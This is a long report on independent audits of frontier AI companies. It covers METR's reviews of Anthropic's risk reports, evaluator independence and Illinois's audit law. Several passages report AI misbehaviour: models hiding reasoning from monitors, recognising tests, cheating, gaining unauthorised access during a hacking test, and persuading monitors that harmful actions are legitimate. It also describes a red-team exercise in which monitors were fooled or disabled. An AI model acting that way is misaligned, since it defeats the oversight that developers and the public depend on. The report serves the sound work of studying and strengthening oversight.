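- **An industry levy** could raise large sums from small contributions. If developers with combined revenue of $10 billion paid 0.1 per cent, the resulting $10 million would cover between 16 and 33 AAL-1 audits a year at the estimated prices.

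In August 2026, Brundage suggested pooled industry funding or a rule that "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Such a rule would stop a company from rewarding a lenient auditor with another contract, but someone else would have to choose the auditor. The January paper had called for progress on new payment models by the end of 2026.

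Refusing payment does not make an auditor fully independent. AVERI takes no cash from frontier companies or their executives, but it accepts computing credits from several of them. METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, but it needed OpenAI's permission to see the evidence, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. It also admitted that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

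Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as the company's risk teams and the right to publish what they find. Anthropic could still redact sensitive information, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that a company that begins by reserving the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

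### Trying out deeper access

Brundage and colleagues said AAL-2 would first need better ways to protect companies' intellectual property. An evaluator who sends questions to a company's model usually reveals the test to the company, which could train later models to pass it. If the company hands over the model instead, the weights might leak.

In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a way around this problem that it had developed with AVERI, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and others. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the software that managed the process. The process relied on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. Google and AVERI first approved the code that would run there. Google's model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and AVERI's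 test questions then entered the enclave in encrypted form. The model answered the questions, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Singapore's institute ran a second evaluation with its own questions.

MINT Research reports that the enclave added less than 5 per cent to the computing load. Legal agreements and code reviews cost more, so faster chips would barely reduce the price. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code and relied on Google's own services to verify the record of what had run. An AAL-1 or AAL-2 auditor might accept this reliance on the company, but an AAL-4 auditor must assume that the company will exploit any opportunity to cheat. The pilot also used a model small enough to run on one chip. AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score, so the pilot tested a method of access, not a complete audit.

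Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, wants outsiders to examine training as well, and hopes to do this work itself. According to MINT Research, Apollo argues that a model may begin to scheme against its developers during training and then learn to hide it before anyone tests the finished version. Assessors would look at intermediate versions, training data and the company's response to warning signs. They could work while training continued, so the company would not have to delay the release. The agreed scope of the Hugging Face investigation, for example, excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training, although OpenAI's own analysis found that complex cheating had increased during a relevant training run.

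### Confidence without a pass mark

An AAL describes how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions, not how safe the company is. An AAL-3 auditor might conclude with great confidence that one developer's safeguards are terrible, while an AAL-1 auditor finds no problem at a safer competitor. In that case, a customer who assumed that a higher level meant a safer company would choose the wrong one.

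Brundage and colleagues treat what counts as safe enough as a separate question from how deep an audit goes. They propose that auditors judge companies against regulations, industry practice and the companies' own policies. But the regulations require little of substance, and they observe that company policies often set a very high threshold for unacceptable risk and make vague claims about safeguards. An auditor could therefore spend $1 million confirming that a company follows a policy that would stop almost nothing. Some researchers have proposed that governments set a maximum level of risk and let private bodies find efficient ways to stay below it. Brundage and colleagues mention this idea but don't endorse it.

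The scale also does not determine what happens after a bad result. Brundage and colleagues expect companies to correct some problems before the auditor publishes, but if an AAL-2 auditor discovers that a company skipped its own safety checks, the scale does not require the company to delay the release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testing alone will not make frontier models safe.

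## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it published five reviews of reports in which Anthropic assessed the dangers of its own models. METR agreed each time that the risk was low but became more critical of Anthropic's evidence. Because Anthropic kept releasing models, some reviews described ones it had already superseded. METR has said it never meant to claim to have audited anything, although Brundage and colleagues class these reviews as AAL-1 audits.

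### The pilot review

The first of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), considered whether the company's models might commit sabotage. Sabotage here means actions that a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model writing software for Anthropic might leave a hidden weakness that a later model could exploit. The report concluded that the risk was very low but not quite negligible.

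METR began its review on 20 August 2025. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small team received the unredacted report, an internal critique of it and some of the underlying test data. The team also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about how it had trained the models. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It completed only one interview before publication and found no substantial inconsistencies.

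A question from METR led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. The models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people a chance to notice bad intentions. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to stop writing it down while still behaving badly. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the amount might not have been negligible. METR could not check everything, and had no direct way to verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind each model.

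Anthropic could review METR's text before publication under a non-disclosure agreement, but it made no changes. Anthropic removed some technical details from its own report. METR had seen those details and judged the redactions reasonable, because the details would have helped competitors and added little to the public's understanding of the risk.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Opus 4, and used some of the redacted information to confirm that the conclusion also applied to Opus 4.1. The risk report defined which future models the conclusion would cover, so a new release would not necessarily make it obsolete. This was useful by the time the review appeared on 28 October, because Anthropic had already released Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

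### Anthropic's argument as the criteria

No outside standard specified how much sabotage risk was acceptable or what evidence would rule it out, so METR examined Anthropic's own argument. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. The company also listed nine routes from sabotage to catastrophe and argued that each contributed little risk.

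For each claim, METR asked whether Anthropic had supplied enough information, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with the claim. It graded its objections as minor, significant or critical. METR had no critical objections, meaning ones likely to affect the report's main conclusion.

For example, METR objected to Anthropic's second claim, that Opus 4 would have to plan a deception in writing, where monitors could see it. METR said training might teach a model to conceal a bad goal by habit, without any written plan. It graded the objection as significant but still thought sabotage was unlikely because Opus 4's abilities were so limited.

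An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The final version listed nine minor and three significant ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. Making fixes before publication, as authors do in scientific peer review, probably improved the report, but readers of the final version cannot see all the weaknesses METR first found.

Another reviewer might have graded the same objections differently, because "significant" has no measurable definition here. Anthropic also sets the thresholds in its safety policy and can change them between reviews. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a threshold for the automation of AI research that was updated since the previous report.

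### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

METR's second review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covers the 11 February 2026 version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. A separate review covers a version METR received on 3 March, and METR published both reviews on 12 March. METR again saw the unredacted text and other internal material, and commented on the redactions. It found the evidence generally clear and agreed that the risk was low, but warned that Opus 4.6 might have behaved better in tests because it recognised them as tests.

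The third review was harsher. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development in any field. Anthropic gave METR additional internal material and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic based part of its case on a survey of how its employees used the model. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

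METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because it had also tested Opus 4.6 itself, and because by May nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any major field.

An auditor of the gas suppliers' chatbot could be in the same position. Suppose the software company tries to prove that the chatbot misses at most one leak report in 1,000 by showing that it forwarded all 100 reports in a test. The auditor knows that 100 reports are far too few, but has separately sent 3,000 messages and found no misses. The auditor can therefore accept the company's claim but reject its proof. A reader told only that the auditor agrees may assume that the company's methods are sound, and the company may use them for a more dangerous product.

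Some of METR's additional evidence existed only because people had been using Opus 4.6 for months. The delay made METR's conclusion better informed, but that evidence came too late to help decide whether the model was safe to release.

A lack of reported incidents can also mean that nobody has looked in the right place. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real computer system outside Anthropic during a hacking test. The model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 test records and found three such incidents, but missed this one. It discovered the missing records in August, while gathering material for METR. It then searched about 481 million records, chosen more widely, and found nothing else as serious.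 In March, before Anthropic knew about the incident, METR had agreed that the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was low. METR had already recommended in its pilot review that the company put more effort into finding and documenting incidents.

### Two reviews of the August report

Anthropic published its second full Risk Report on 14 August 2026. In the 186-page report, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, those that act against their developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The report described the company's models as of 15 July, including Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable, unreleased model that Anthropic used internally, called only "Model 2".

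*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the report and describes itself as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the text but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

According to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and doubted that the risk report's methods would reliably have detected a higher risk.

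METR found weaknesses in two important steps of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had used a benchmark of models' ability to act covertly to estimate whether they could evade its monitoring. METR objected that the benchmark left out some tactics that models had since used in real incidents, such as persuading a monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. Anthropic had also argued that severe misalignment appearing only in certain situations was unlikely to go unnoticed. METR pointed to an incident of this kind, which cast doubt on the argument that others were unlikely.

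The internal version also contained examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitoring had responded. These led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public report suggested. METR recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted points and have someone attack the whole monitoring system to find its weaknesses.

In March, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat part of its monitoring. METR (2026) reports that the researcher, playing the role of a misbehaving AI, disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort. However, monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so METR thought it would be very hard for the models of the time to do the same.

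METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR the private version of the report and extensive other internal data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

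*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's risk report with the private one, which was less reassuring. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. Privately, its central estimate was a factor just below two, and it considered a factor above two plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

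### Audit lag

The table shows how long readers waited for METR's conclusions. It also includes METR's assessment of four AI companies in early 2026 and its October study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. For the Opus 4.6 and February reports, the count starts from the report's date, so some of the evidence may be older than that.

| Subject of METR's work | Starting date | Publication | Lag |
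|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report | 20 August 2025 (start of review) | 28 October 2025 | 69 days |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, first version | 11 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | 29 days |
| February Risk Report, automated research | 24 February 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 73 days |
| Four-company exercise | 16 March 2026 (end of assessment period) | 19 May 2026 | 64 days |
| August Risk Report, misalignment | 15 July 2026 | 20 October 2026 | 97 days |
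| August Risk Report, automated research | 15 July 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 113 days |
| Speed of Anthropic's research | 29 October 2026 (end of access) | 5 November 2026 | 7 days |

Anthropic was responsible for part of the delay, because it published the August report 30 days after the date the report described. METR's first review came 67 days after publication and its second came 83 days after. Other reviewers were no faster. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed the February report's section on chemical and biological weapons and published its review in July, more than four months after the report. It had received 110 pages of extra material and asked over 70 follow-up questions in two months.

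Between 15 July and 20 October, Anthropic introduced Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. METR's summary of its tests of Mythos 5.1 appeared on 1 September, 48 days after the date the August report described. If Mythos 5.1 was a material change, the conclusion about Anthropic's latest models had lapsed 49 days before the first review came out. A new model doesn't always increase the risk, but METR had based its agreement mainly on the limited abilities of the July models, so a more capable successor could undermine that reasoning even if Anthropic's safeguards stayed the same.

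METR can work faster when it examines less. METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 before release with 10 business days of access to the model. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR called this a preliminary assessment of the model's ability to do AI research. Anthropic could review and edit the draft, and METR approved the final text.

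METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which non-public evidence it could publish but had no editorial control. The exercise followed a fixed schedule instead of individual releases, which lets an auditor examine models that a company uses internally but never releases. However, a new model can appear the day after the assessment ends.

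### Models that recognise a tester

In the pilot review, METR warned that Opus 4 might learn to recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Transluce added to this concern in August 2026, when it found that models answer more cautiously when users present themselves as employees of AI companies. Even a small average effect can matter, because safety tests often look for rare behaviour.

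Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one of every 100 ordinary conversations, but in only one of 200 when the user appears to work for an AI company. In 100 conversations, a tester who seems to be an employee has a 61 per cent chance of seeing no failures, compared with 37 per cent for one who seems to be an ordinary user. More conversations would raise the tester's chance of seeing a failure, but the measured rate would still be half the rate for ordinary users. An auditor can vary the identities used in tests and compare the results with records of real use, which requires more access than a tester normally gets.

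### Employee-like access

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company bring in outside evaluators. The evaluators would have "ongoing, employee-like access", check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, and said Anthropic would start immediately.

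*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, independent evaluators would see the information and publish their conclusions with supporting evidence. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement, with METR, on 15 October.

春夏冬 reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or, by default, details of the models' architecture. Anthropic thinks leaking those details would be especially damaging and that they are usually unimportant for assessing risk, but it can approve access when they matter.

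Anthropic divides its outside evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier receive only what they need for a narrow study and must get the company's approval to publish. Those in the second tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require them to remove certain kinds of information, such as confidential intellectual property, and has the final say on what falls into those categories, but the evaluators can say whether they think a redaction was justified. METR's six employees are in the top tier, with the same publication rights as the second tier and much deeper access.

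METR began studying Anthropic's research speed two months before the October announcement, so the study is an imperfect test of the new arrangement. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training and interviews with researchers. Brinsa reports that this access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

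Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR's main calculation, based on an index that combines many benchmarks, gave 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about how to measure task difficulty gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the increase to AI but called this a subjective estimate.

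Readers cannot check much of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed that they made the work harder to check but defended them for the same reason. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

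In the pilot, Anthropic removed a few technical details from its own report, and METR found nearly all of them immaterial. By November 2026, METR had more access and published within a week of finishing, but readers had to take far more on trust. This may be hard to avoid when assessing how quickly a company is improving its AI, because the best evidence is also what its competitors would most want. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reasoning without making the evidence public.

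### Funding and cost

METR depends on donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its assessments, though it acknowledges that companies have given it access and tokens for research. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. The money will also fund research and investigations of AI incidents, so it is not all for reviewing Anthropic.

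The closest available figure to a price is the roughly $5 million that METR (2025) sought for each of its main lines of work in 2026. At AVERI's budgeted rate of about $464,000 per person per year, a six-person team working full time inside Anthropic would cost about $2.8 million a year, excluding computing. Anthropic's employees would also spend time on interviews and finding records.

Anthropic wants a pooled fund or governments to pay for such work in the long run, but neither source exists yet. For now it is discussing trials in which non-profit evaluators, including METR, would use their own money. It will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for similar evaluations. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on this field over five years. A donor-funded evaluator has no fee from the company to lose if it criticises the company, but few donors could support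 teams inside every frontier developer indefinitely.

### Disputes over METR's independence

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), the harshest criticism of the arrangement, appeared a month before it began and argues that METR is not a meaningful check. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. SE Gyges argues that such ties to a company would probably disqualify an accountant from auditing it. Anthropic's definition of independence requires evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally, but it does not cover friendships.

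SE Gyges also sees financial ties between METR and Anthropic. The tokens METR accepts are worth money, even if it uses them only for research. METR split off from an organisation that had received funding from Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and co-wrote the pilot report that METR reviewed. SE Gyges concedes that METR appears to have mostly cut its ties to Coefficient Giving, but notes that $10 million of METR's recent funding came from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had financed.

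METR responds to such conflicts by disclosing them and reducing them where it can. Its reviews also contain criticism that a compliant evaluator would have had reason to leave out, such as its judgment that the July models might have crossed the early warning threshold. But it has accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion in all five reviews. This could be because the company was right each time or because METR is reluctant to contradict it. It is not yet possible to tell which, because METR has not reviewed a report that independent evidence later showed to be wrong.

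METR had about 35 employees when SE Gyges wrote, while Anthropic had thousands. The new donations may let METR hire more people, but six evaluators cannot follow every important decision at a company that size. They have to choose what to examine and rely on Anthropic's employees to tell them about the rest. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to the team as openly as they would to colleagues who work on alignment. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

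Bank supervisors have more power than METR, a difference that Amodei's comparison with banking overlooks. They work for the government, and a bank cannot dismiss them after a bad report. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and could end the arrangement. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings under the October terms, and METR can tell the public what access it received, so ending that access would probably attract attention. But publicity would not restore METR's access or force Anthropic to fix a problem.

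Working inside the company may also change the evaluators' outlook, which is the "cultural capture" that Lilian Edwards warned about. To prevent leaks, Anthropic's terms separate the six evaluators from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. The team therefore cannot freely discuss the evidence with colleagues outside, while it shares an office with the people it assesses. Anthropic eventually wants several organisations to have the same access and publish their own analyses, so that one team could expose another's leniency. In October 2026 METR was the only organisation in the top tier.

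## Illinois's audit law and whether standards must come first

Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, but from 2028 Illinois will require developers of its size to hire an outside auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. Several technology trade groups opposed it, arguing that nobody had yet written standards for such an audit or certified anyone to perform one.

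### What the law requires

The audit requirement applies to any company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A start-up with less revenue needs no audit, however capable its model is.

The law covers catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The law does not cover biased hiring software, for example.

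From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten subjects. These include how the company defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model reaches one, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. The company chooses the thresholds and can change them, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

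Illinois's law limits the yearly audit to Section 10, which covers the framework, the reports that developers publish with new models, and the ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor doesn't have to check compliance with the whistleblower protections or the duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, which are in other sections. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) both describe the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the whole law. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given the senior staff responsible for the framework real authority.

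The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must be competent, which includes having experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. The law does not limit how much of an audit firm's income can come from one developer.

The auditor has a right to all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes. The law does not mention interviews or direct tests of a model, so an auditor who wants either may have to negotiate for it. This could be a serious gap if Maurice Chiodo is right that auditors need access to people above all.

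In a signed report, the auditor says whether the company has "substantially complied" and describes any material deviations, the methods used and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The company may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removed. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the law allows redactions there too, so they may have to decide whether to seek a penalty without seeing everything the auditor found.

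The emergency management agency can fine developers that fail to file a yearly statement of their ownership and contact details, but only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaches of the audit and framework rules. A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimated that the price of an AAL-2 audit would also start at $1 million, so skipping the first audit might cost no more than buying a thorough one. A bad report doesn't require the company to delay a release, though it may give the attorney general evidence of a violation.

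Brundage and colleagues observed in January that developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments. Illinois's law reduces that influence but sets no deadline for finishing an audit. Suppose an auditor examines a company's conduct up to 31 December 2028 and delivers the report three months later. If the company takes the full 30 days to publish it, the audit lag is 120 days, longer than for any of METR's reviews of Anthropic. A long lag does less harm in this kind of audit, because a conclusion about whether a company follows its procedures can remain valid after a new model is released.

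### What "generally accepted auditing standards" could mean

The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but defines neither term. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are rules for auditing financial statements. They cover planning, evidence and reporting, and contain nothing about AI.

An auditor could instead use a general standard for examining things other than financial accounts, such as ISAE 3000. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, by the audit firm BABL AI, recommends this approach, which would also suit the firm's business. Under ISAE 3000, the practitioner draws the conclusion and a different person, who can be an outside technical expert, measures the subject. In Illinois, an accounting firm could therefore sign the report while a specialist laboratory examined the company's safety tests.

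Such a partnership might solve a problem described in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026). Large accounting firms know how to audit a company against its stated controls but have not yet built expertise in frontier models into that work. AI evaluation laboratories have that expertise, but they test models and do not usually certify compliance. Malackowski and Malackowski, who founded an AI assurance company, also think the law forbids the research relationships that many of these laboratories have with developers. The law's text bans only a "financial interest", and it is unclear whether that includes the free computing credits METR accepts from AI companies.

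Even if every auditor adopted ISAE 3000, their reports could differ greatly in depth. The Illinois law doesn't specify limited or reasonable assurance, or how much evidence an auditor needs. Suppose a developer promises that a manager will approve every request to copy model weights, but 5 per cent of requests go through without approval. An auditor who checks 25 randomly chosen requests has a 28 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong, compared with 5 per cent for an auditor who checks 60. Both could report that the developer had substantially complied, and a reader would have to study their methods to see the difference.

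### What an auditor could use today

Several organisations have published standards or guidance that an Illinois auditor could use, but most of it concerns how companies manage AI and how auditors should work. Much less of it addresses how dangerous a model may be.

The best-known American guide for deciding what to examine is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST, the US government's standards institute, published in 2023. It is voluntary and organises risk management under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. An auditor can use it to spot that a company has no process for, say, responding to incidents. But it leaves the company to choose its own tests and decide how much risk to accept.

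ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, turns similar ideas into requirements for a company's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI. A company can be certified as meeting these requirements, as Anthropic has been. The certificate is evidence that the company has an organised way of managing risk, but it does not show that any particular model is safe.

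Agreement on how to test models is weaker. NIST outlined a standard on testing and evaluation but did not expect the standard to recommend specific methods, because methods were changing too quickly. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading developers, asked for a separate appendix on advanced general-purpose AI and offered its own reports as a starting point. NIST has also launched a programme to evaluate models on blind test data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Blind data would make it harder for developers to train their models to pass.

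In July 2026, an international network of government AI institutes published guidance on automated evaluations, in which software scores a model's answers. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), describes the guidance as useful to third-party evaluators, among others. The guidance could make two auditors' test results easier to compare, but it would not help them decide whether someone at the audited company ignored a warning. In an earlier discussion described by UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, participants left more basic questions open, including which measurements to prioritise, how much to disclose and how flexible a report template should be.

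An Illinois auditor would rely mainly on the developer's own framework to decide what result is acceptable. The framework might state, for example, that the company will not release a model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. An auditor can audit against that limit if "substantial" has a measurable meaning, but the company sets the limit itself, and a competitor may choose a looser one.

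AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, has more detailed requirements. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, launched it in 2025 with more than 50 controls and quarterly technical retests. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes certification as adversarial testing combined with an audit of the company's controls. Schellman became the first authorised auditor in February (Schellman, 2026), and Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, lists BDO and Grant Thornton among the others. AIUC-1 would suit the gas suppliers' chatbot well, but it covers the use of agents in business, not whether a frontier developer is managing catastrophic risk adequately.

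Rules for conducting an audit are more developed. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) governs the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Its published contents list includes a mandatory annex on how much time an audit should take, which could prevent certifiers from competing by doing less work. An Illinois auditor could borrow the annex's method, but the law doesn't require it and the annex was not written for audits of catastrophic risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes how its members use outside assessors to confirm their claims or supply missing expertise, but it leaves developers to judge when an outside assessment is appropriate.

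ISO/IEC 42006 also sets competence requirements for certifiers' staff because this certification market is new, as BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) notes. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, focuses on independence. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators have full editorial control and no other significant business with the developers they assess. It also asks developers to admit several organisations and let them disclose their disagreements.

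The Forum has a longer set of rules, AEF-1, for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that its conflict-of-interest checks miss recent employment at the assessed company, past consulting and pending job offers. The checks also do not address an evaluator's fear of losing access after a critical report. The Illinois law has similar gaps. It bars auditors from having a financial interest in the company but does not expressly stop them from accepting a job there a month after signing the report.

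Developers would have no licence or public register to check when deciding which firms qualify under the Illinois law. Other states have begun to create such a licence or register, and the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to accredit and fund evaluators.

### NetChoice's argument for waiting

NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, testified against the bill on 26 May. It argued that a company cannot obtain an audit that follows generally accepted standards if none exist for the safety of frontier models. It added that there were no licensed auditors or agreed methodology, and that the bill provided no way to create them. It concluded that developers would face penalties of up to $3 million for failing to meet an impossible requirement. NetChoice wanted legislators to remove the audit requirement,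 or to commission a study and require audits only once the necessary standards and auditors existed.

The law requires accepted auditing standards, and general ones exist, although NetChoice was right that frontier AI has no recognised audit standard of its own. An accounting firm could meet the competence requirement by contracting with experts in frontier safety, but such experts are scarce.

The objection about penalties is stronger. The law protects a company that makes a misleading statement reasonably and in good faith, but not one whose auditor used inadequate methods. A developer could hire a respected firm in 2028 and learn afterwards that the attorney general does not accept the firm's work as an audit. NYU Stern's centre suggests that the state's emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what counts as adequate, which would reduce this risk.

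NetChoice also complained that an auditor could not apply vague terms such as "unreasonable catastrophic risk". The enacted law contains neither that phrase nor "child safety risk", which NetChoice also criticised. It still refers to "meaningful human oversight" but does not specify whether a person must review every decision or every tenth one, as NetChoice asked. The warning that compliance costs would fall hardest on start-ups is weaker, because the audit applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

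### Cotra's argument for evidence first

NetChoice wanted to postpone outside scrutiny until standards existed. Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, also doubts that AI is ready for audits, but for a different reason. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wants more scrutiny now, but thinks outsiders should investigate open questions before anyone expects them to verify companies' claims.

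An auditor can verify a claim only if it is precise enough for evidence to prove or disprove it, and Cotra considers companies' claims about the risk of people losing control of AI far too general. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught their models only to do well on those benchmarks. Even a sound measurement might soon be out of date, because AI that improves itself could suddenly become much more capable.

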